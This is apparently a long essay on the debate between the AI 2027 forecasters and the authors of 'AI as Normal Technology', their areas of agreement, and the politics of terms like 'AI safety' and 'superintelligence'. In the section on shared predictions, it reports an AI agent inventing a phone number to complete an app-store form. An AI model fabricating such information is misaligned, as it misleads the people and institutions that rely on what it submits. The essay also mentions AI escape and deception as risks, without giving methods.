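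While the team was writing the new scenario, Lifland told Filan that AI 2027 was a prediction and that the new one would be at least partly a recommendation, with the US government acting as the team hoped it would. Both scenarios have a date in the title and tell a story about the future, so readers have to notice this difference for themselves. The Faster, Please! newsletter *FP! Week In Review #41* argues that a single absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario, and names the deal with China as that premise. This objection would be strong against a forecast but is weaker against a plan, because people can propose things they don't expect to happen. However, a plan that depends on another government's consent has to give that government a reason to agree.

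Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would work, even to an audience that probably won't listen. According to tportal, he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that phrases such as "Plan A" will already be part of public debate by then.

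## What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agreed on

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, and people have contrasted the two ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. Seven months later, the two teams published a joint essay after finding, to their surprise, that they expected much the same things over the next few years.

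### What "normal" was supposed to mean

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a new ability in the laboratory changes society only after several stages. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe these stages. Researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies build products such as code editors on it, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

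AI as Normal Technology predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were puzzled when interest in the essay rose after the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. In a guide in their newsletter, which has the same name as the essay, they wrote that a weak model is no reason to agree with them and a breakthrough is no reason to disagree. This is consistent with their theory, but it means that news about models can hardly test it.

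The title *AI as Normal Technology* caused some of the confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor would have preferred "AI as Technology", but wanted to contrast their view with the belief that AI is an exception to history. A review on the legal site Jotwell praises the label and predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. The AI 2027 team titled its reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

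### How the joint essay came about

Written replies had not helped much. Narayanan and Kapoor thought Scott Alexander's response mostly talked past them, and expected that a point-by-point answer would talk past him too. The AI 2027 team kept asking them what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider such scenarios pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred moderated conversations that participants could edit before publication, because these let people ask stupid questions.

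In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, looked there for strongly held disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft of a joint article from his conversations with them, which the teams rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Kapoor, Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen (2025). The article credits Carlini only in a note.

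Carlini did some of the work of an ambassador, like the physicists who spent time among astronomers, but an ambassador belongs to one group and reports back to it. Carlini had to state each team's position well enough for that team to sign it, in a text that the other team would also sign. This is a demanding test of interactional expertise, though it helped that all six already worked on AI, so nobody had to learn a new science. His role also gave him influence over the essay's subject matter, and each of its eleven headings states an agreement.

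### Taking away the word "normal"

The five authors define "strong AGI" because people use the term differently. They mean AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. Under that definition, they agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade.

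They don't mention Chalmers, but the method of elimination leads to the same place. Without the word "normal", the two agreements become these:

- Until strong AGI exists, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably move to other tasks. Research will speed up only modestly because of bottlenecks. Industries will hand over work slowly.
- If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, people will have few tasks to move to, because AI will be better at the new ones as well.

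The titles of the two original essays suggest a contradiction about what AI is, but both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed in the near future. They disagree about how likely strong AGI is to arrive soon. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it will more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon.

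People who agree about the effects of strong AGI could still plan for very different futures if they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Suppose both teams give social upheaval a 90% chance if strong AGI arrives within a decade and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Someone who thinks strong AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in that time should put the chance of upheaval at 56% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05). Someone who thinks it has a 5% chance of arriving should put the chance of upheaval at about 9%.

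The agreement is weaker than it looks, partly because strong AGI is defined as a system that can do everything better and more cheaply than people, which leaves little to dispute about whether it would be normal. Both teams also qualified their agreement. The AI 2027 team added in a note that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the second statement only for a fast arrival, and think their framework might survive a slow one.

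Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also argues conditionally in his newsletter, *Import AI 458*, that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects (Clark, 2026).

### What they still disagree about

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| **Can a company build strong AGI in a laboratory?** | No, it would need long experience of the real world | Current progress points that way |
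| **What do benchmark scores show about jobs?** | Little, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | More, especially scores on AI research tasks |
| **What happens when AI does AI research?** | Obstacles outside the AI system still limit progress | Progress accelerates dramatically |

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. If that were only a definition, the claim that nobody can build AGI in a laboratory would be trivially true. The factual question is whether a company could train a system that did unfamiliar jobs well from the start, or whether it would need years of trial and error in those jobs. They point to self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop because engineers had to make the cars safer before they could collect better data on the road.

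AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the limit on learning speed depends on how much a learner gets from each hour of experience, and sees no reason why AI should stop at human efficiency. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that societies won't, and shouldn't, allow rapid experiments on people. A more efficient learner might need fewer drug trials, but each trial would still have to last long enough for side effects to appear.

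Both teams agree that there is a gap between AI systems' benchmark scores and their practical usefulness, and disagree only about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor say the tests have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't measure the ability people care about. A system might fix software faults in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The AI 2027 team still treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks, as important evidence of how soon AI companies could automate their own research.

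The teams also read evidence about adoption differently. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The 76% and the 0.5–3.5% can both be right, since the first counts users and the second counts time. The teams could still disagree about whether brief use matters. The AI Futures Project thinks it does, because an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

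The AI Futures Project calls automated research its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote little about it. Even here, one apparent difference is only a matter of wording. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a "gradual increase" in automation. The AI Futures Project agrees, but points out that the face of Mount Everest is gradual too and nobody would want to ski down it, so what matters is how steep the increase will be.

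Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research means faster progress, because AI researchers concentrate on popular ideas. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project agrees that conformity is a risk, but expects AI companies to adopt their own newest models at once, without the regulations and habits that slow adoption in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

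### How the shared predictions have fared

The five authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps even ARC-AGI-3. Saturating a benchmark meant matching or beating human experts on all its tasks. GPT-6 Astra came close to this on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, at least on the harness with OpenAI's memory features. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several well-known benchmarks that have needed harder successors within two years, and reports that the successors are approaching their own limits. The prediction is doing well, though the five authors said only that saturation was possible.

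They also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. Kapoor and colleagues tested this kind of work by asking an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. Besides the easier work of writing the app, the agent had to put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It finished and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

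The agent made some odd mistakes. It forgot where to find its login details and had to ask, and when a form required a phone number, it made one up. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. One success is also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails four times out of five still has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. The experiment shows that AI can now complete a tedious bureaucratic process, which is compatible with the prediction that it will sometimes fail at one.

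Another shared claim has held up less well. The joint essay said that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, criticised Google for not releasing the code or the prompt, which was thousands of lines long. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost alone for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. If so, AI can work autonomously for long periods on some tasks while it is still normal by the essay's standard.

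The agreement may also be weakening on the AI 2027 side. All five expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, though the AI 2027 authors agreed only barely. Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. That would make such an ordinary 2029 less likely, although automated research isn't the same as strong AGI.

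### The promised metrics

At the end of the essay, the five authors called for metrics that would show in advance which future is coming, and said they were already working on some together. They don't seem to have published any as of early October 2026.

The closest thing is the app experiment, the first in a planned series called CRUX, though no author of AI 2027 helped write the paper. Kapoor and colleagues run one task at a time and study the agent's logs closely, so they can show what an agent can do but can't rank models or identify a trend. One of their next subjects is the automation of AI research, where the two teams' expectations differ most.

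A discussion on Steve Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, shows why good metrics are hard to find. Newman, who also co-wrote the CRUX paper, had written that the two views lead to the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the views before then. He expects plenty of such evidence, though it will need careful interpretation. Newman changed his sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge "much".

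Kokotajlo and Newman interpreted the same revenue figures differently. Kokotajlo pointed out that the leading AI companies were earning more than AI 2027 had predicted, and he takes revenue as a fairly direct sign of what AI can do in the real world. Newman agreed that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $60 billion a year, was extraordinary for such a young technology. But he thought it very low for systems as powerful as the benchmarks imply, which suggests that firms find AI hard to use.

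A better measure would be uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up its own development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to limit it, while the AI 2027 team expects it to climb steeply. But Lifland says nobody can observe uplift directly, so his team's figures are educated guesses. The team has already lowered its estimate for early 2025. An outside body with access to a company's records could perhaps measure uplift better by timing the same research projects with and without AI.

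### Common aims instead of common predictions

RAND made a similar attempt in March 2026 with *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, in which Predd, Baker and colleagues want to turn polarised arguments into work on concrete strategies. They say that, whichever camp is right, humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with AI in which people keep "meaningful agency", and enough stability between rival powers to build it. According to RAND's *Framing the Challenge*, its centre on the geopolitics of AGI aims to move "beyond definitional disagreements".

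Yuan's (2026) *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* introduces a Chinese version of the paper published at Fudan University. Yuan describes one camp as insisting on rapid progress and the other as seeing AI as a threat to human existence. The claim that most struck the Chinese editors was that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose their "capacity for self-determination".

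Carlini's group defined its key term and then looked for shared predictions. Predd and colleagues look for shared aims, which more people can accept, but "agency" and "self-determination" are as vague as "normal". A government may take self-determination to mean freedom from a foreign rival, while a citizen may take it to mean freedom from machines or from that government. Both could support the same strategy but disagree once someone had to decide how much power to give a national AI system.

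The five authors' shared aims worked better when tied to specific measures. They agree that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should test advanced models, and that the law should protect whistleblowers better. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will happen. Galison found that physicists could likewise accept the same procedure for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs.

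The workshop's failure to find a disagreement didn't show that the teams were converging. Two views of AI can agree for a while and differ later, just as the rival electron theories agreed at low speeds, and the five authors say they "wildly" disagree about the distant future. But the agreement stops people from drawing the wrong lesson from the next few years. An ordinary 2027 wouldn't refute the AI 2027 team's present view, and saturated benchmarks wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

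The long-run dispute matters again when a policy is expensive, as with Kokotajlo's proposal to move computing power away from automating AI research. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued that governments need a much stronger justification for measures that restrict activity before any harm has occurred, or that burden companies for what malicious users might do. Kokotajlo's proposal would do the first. Whether it would also burden companies for risks that others create depends on where the danger comes from, because if a company's own AI system might escape its control, the company is creating the risk.

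## Who chooses the words safety, security and superintelligence

Five authors defined strong AGI in the joint essay, and each could have refused to sign it. Groups that share a word are often less equal than that. In September 2026 the White House announced that the presidents of the United States and China had agreed to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", but the Chinese government went on calling it AI.

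### Huvila's argument about power

In *The politics of boundary objects*, Huvila (2011) studied archaeological reports that pass between groups with conflicting interests, and argued that such documents help people gain authority over other groups. If an archaeologist describes a ditch as the edge of a prehistoric village and builders later fill it in, a planner deciding which land to protect has only that description to go on.

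The online essay *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* quotes Huvila's general claim that making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention". Huvila takes the idea of hegemony from the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe. Roughly, a group has hegemony when other people accept its description of things as the way things are.

The word "always" makes the claim hard to test, because a failed attempt is still an attempt. It is easier to find out how much power a group gained through a particular word, by asking:

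1. Who wrote the definition?
2. Who would lose something, such as money, a job or an invitation, by not using the word?
3. Has anyone refused to use it, and what happened then?

The first answer proves little by itself. Grinnell wrote the museum's collecting rules, but an amateur who disliked them could stop sending him animals.

According to the online essay, Geoffrey Bowker and Star applied the concept of boundary objects only where groups are relatively equal, and excluded the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed. Collins and colleagues also class boundary objects as a voluntary form of cooperation. A word that nobody can refuse is therefore no longer a boundary object and belongs in an enforced trading zone.

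*Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) reviews later work on boundary object theory, including a proposal that people can steer a joint project through a shared object by restricting information or by giving some people's expertise more recognition. It also repeats Star's warning that treating a single word as a boundary object seldom yields much insight. Words matter more once governments and funders attach jobs, grants and meetings to them, as they have with "AI safety".

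### What "AI safety" includes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from a simple definition in which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They find similar definitions in an influential 2016 research agenda, on Wikipedia, and in the stated purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. Under this definition, research on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy is AI safety research.

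Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people in the field often treat those subjects as marginal. Many describe the goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, or regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Philosophers distinguish the manifest concept, which is the meaning people believe they are using, from the operative concept, which is the meaning that guides them. A researcher can sincerely accept the broad definition and still leave a study of racial bias out of a list of safety papers.

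The gap matters because a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, how they judge one another's work and whom governments consult as experts. It could also create an illusion of consensus like the one surrounding AGI. A minister who hears the broad definition may think she has consulted the whole field when she has met only people who work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

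Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of safety may be too broad to organise a field. It covers studies of both how warehouse robots injure workers and whether an AI system could deceive its developers, which need different training. But medicine includes both surgeons and epidemiologists, and the closer integration they ask for between the two kinds of research doesn't require everyone to have the same skills. A funder who cares only about catastrophes could also say "catastrophic risk" and leave "safety" for the whole subject.

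Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, traced how three fields came to define danger differently:

| Field | Danger it concentrates on | Typical work | Meeting places in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | Human extinction | Forecasting AI, and matching its goals to human ones | Workshops at large AI conferences, and talks at laboratories |
| **Fair machine learning** | Inequality | Measuring and correcting unequal treatment | Its own conference |
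| **Human-in-the-loop autonomy**, such as self-driving cars | Accidents | Predicting human behaviour and guaranteeing safe control | Established robotics conferences |

Andrus and colleagues argue that each field describes a social problem in a form its own techniques can solve, and thereby claims authority over the problem. Students who learn the techniques also learn the description. As a remedy, the paper proposes that graduate students in AI work on real public problems as part of their training.

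On funding, Andrus and colleagues report only that AI safety had attracted industry leaders and philanthropic organisations concerned with long-term threats to human existence. This shows that funders were interested, but not that they changed what the term meant. One could test for that influence by comparing how researchers described the same work before and after applying for safety grants. Academic standing can't explain why the catastrophic meaning became more common, because in 2021 fairness researchers had their own conference and safety researchers did not.

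"Safety" is a hard word to argue against because few people will say they oppose it. Huvila and colleagues mention research on similar ideas, such as "best practices", which are so abstract that nobody can argue against them. People who dislike what "safety" has come to include can dispute its definition or, if they run the institution, choose another word.

### Two institutes change their names

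In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, although it gained a criminal misuse team, to be run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

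If the institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start, both statements could be nearly true, and the new name would have brought the manifest meaning closer to the operative one that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. The institute's estimates of how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks fit the word "security" well. But in summer 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research, which a general reader would probably not expect from that name.

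In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made the centre industry's main contact in the government and told it to test models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. It was also to assess rival countries' systems and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

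These changes can be described without the words "safety" and "security". Both bodies kept testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking. The British one ruled out a focus on bias, while the American one took on promoting its country's industry, so the American change was larger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the old American institute's purpose as "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", which mentions neither industry nor foreign rivals.

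Ministers changed the instructions and the names together, so nobody can tell whether a new name alone would have changed the work. Japan and South Korea kept the word "safety" for their own institutes in 2025, and researchers kept writing about AI safety.

### "Superintelligence" in Washington and Beijing

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than people at almost every mental task, a sense the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in a 2014 book. The Trump administration uses it as a name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes President Trump's effort to rename AI throughout the federal government, and reports that officials said "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" throughout a press briefing on 25 September. Four days later, six companies signed a voluntary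 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns internal controls and outside audits of the AI they already develop.

The briefing on 25 September was about Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* presents the agreement as fact in its introduction.

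The Chinese statement called the new talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". When journalists asked about the difference, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China respects the American choice of term and that the parties could seek consensus as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Two days later another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still used China's term when he promised further exchanges through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports.

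Neither government had changed its usage by late November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a dialogue on "superintelligence", or SI, in which the US and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders, "It's superintelligence, that's what it is", and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's July speech, in which he called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation".

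Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to ensure "that AI remains under human control". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

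The missing definition could decide whether the agreement covers a drone that uses today's software to choose and attack targets without human approval. If "SI" means AI in general, Bessent's version of the agreement forbids using such a drone in any major military action. If it means a system far beyond human ability, the agreement may not cover any weapon that exists. Each government could sincerely keep its own version of the promise and accuse the other of breaking it. To avoid this, the negotiators could drop both names and define the covered systems by what they do, for instance as any system that selects a target without human approval.

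Astronomers have also objected to a name that went beyond the facts. Physicists called the first large gravitational-wave detectors an observatory. Collins and colleagues report "much bad feeling" among astronomers, who complained that the project was a physics experiment. It became an observatory in fact once it detected gravitational waves, and this could resolve the complaint because both professions could recognise a detection. By contrast, nobody has agreed on an observation that would show "superintelligence" to be the right name for AI.

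The official usage could confuse people who read forecasts. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. An official who has learned to call every chatbot superintelligence might wonder why a forecast predicts something already in use. Forecasters would have to describe the abilities they are predicting, which they should do anyway.

### Economists' measures and funders' questions

A field can also gain influence over others by supplying the measure they all use. Economists did this with transformative AI, which many writers came to define by a rate of economic growth. People without economic training now argue about whether AI will raise growth to 30%.

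Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, is a poor measure of some of the things that other professions forecast. California's SB 53 treats $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe, but that is only about 0.003% of the roughly $30 trillion that the United States produces in a year. The law's other threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, would barely affect GDP. If security scholars had to express every danger as a change in growth, their concerns would seem negligible.

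GDP can also miss benefits. If a free chatbot replaces a million $80 medical consultations with equally good advice, patients are better off, but measured output falls by $80 million unless the doctors find other paid work.

Security scholars' thresholds also miss some harms. A small fall in wages for 50 million people would not be an incident under SB 53, although it could cost workers far more than $1 billion. GDP spread without economists forcing anyone to use it, partly because governments already publish it every quarter, while no office publishes a figure for how close the world came to a disaster.

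Funders and survey organisers influence terms by deciding what to ask. The 2023 survey of AI researchers showed that changing the wording can move a median date by decades, so whoever chooses the wording can greatly affect the headline. In Karger and colleagues' survey on economic growth, the organisers wrote the AI scenarios and paid experts about $800 each, on average, to make forecasts based on them.

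An expert who thought the scenarios were badly conceived could decline and lose only the fee. Most of those invited did not finish, whatever their reasons, but a median does not reflect refusals. Organisers could ask people who decline whether they objected to the questions, and publish the answers.

The survey was also an exchange between the two fields. Economists had to accept descriptions of AI that many of them thought unlikely, and AI experts had to express AI's effects as economic growth.

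### What the weaker side can do with a word

People can make good use of a word that a more powerful group chose. Colonial police helped spread Police Motu, but people later used it in everyday life. Huvila and colleagues describe a study of national guidelines for clinical practice, which aligned medicine and nursing. Writing the guidelines was political, because those involved tried to use them to promote their own concerns. But once a guideline exists, a nurse can cite it to a senior doctor who wants to ignore it.

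Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "AI safety" in this way when they quote the broad definitions published by leading researchers and the US institute, and argue that these already include bias and privacy. Researchers who have promised to reduce harm from AI in general have to explain why they neglect some of it. The British institute no longer has to explain why it neglects bias, because its minister has openly excluded a focus on it. A narrower name can be more honest and still deprive weaker groups of an argument they were using.

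Those with enough power can also refuse a word. China has its own AI companies and diplomatic weight, so the talks went ahead although it didn't adopt the American word. The two governments had also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. They can use different names for such a channel, provided they agree on what counts as an incident.

This arrangement may be safer in one respect than a single agreed name. The counterfeit boundary objects that Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe mislead because each group believes the other shares its meaning. American and Chinese officials can hardly make that mistake about "super intelligence", because the difference in meaning is public.

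### Whether these are enforced trading zones

The cases differ a great deal in how far one group imposed the terms on the others:

| Who uses the word | Who chose it | What refusing would cost | Enforced zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Researchers who study harm from AI ("safety")** | Researchers, laboratories and funders, over many years | Possibly grants and invitations | No |
| **Staff of the two renamed institutes** | Ministers | Probably their jobs | Yes |
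| **US federal officials ("super intelligence")** | The president | Possibly their standing | Probably |
| **Companies that signed the accord** | The White House | No legal penalty, perhaps goodwill | Partly |
| **The Chinese government** | The White House | Nothing visible so far | No |
| **Forecasters who use GDP or answer surveys** | Economists and survey organisers | Attention, or a fee | No |

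For the institutes' staff, the enforcement is ordinary employment, which seems mild compared with galley slavery. But Collins and colleagues put both galley slaves and contractors who deliver a specified product in the enforced category. An evaluator at the British institute can test whether a model helps with hacking without agreeing that "security" is the better word.

The evidence about federal officials is weaker. Their consistent wording at one briefing suggests they were instructed to use it, but some may have copied the president to please him.

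The accord is the hardest case to classify. The companies could legally have declined to sign, and they are not obliged to call their own products superintelligence. But a company that sells to the government and hopes for light regulation has good reasons to sign regardless of the document's title. It is unclear how free the choice was without knowing whether any company asked for a different title and what answer it got.

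Huvila's argument explains part of what happened in AI safety, although "enforced" is the wrong description there. Fairness researchers kept their own conference and vocabulary, but they could lose their say in government decisions made in the name of safety, even if no one ordered them to do anything.
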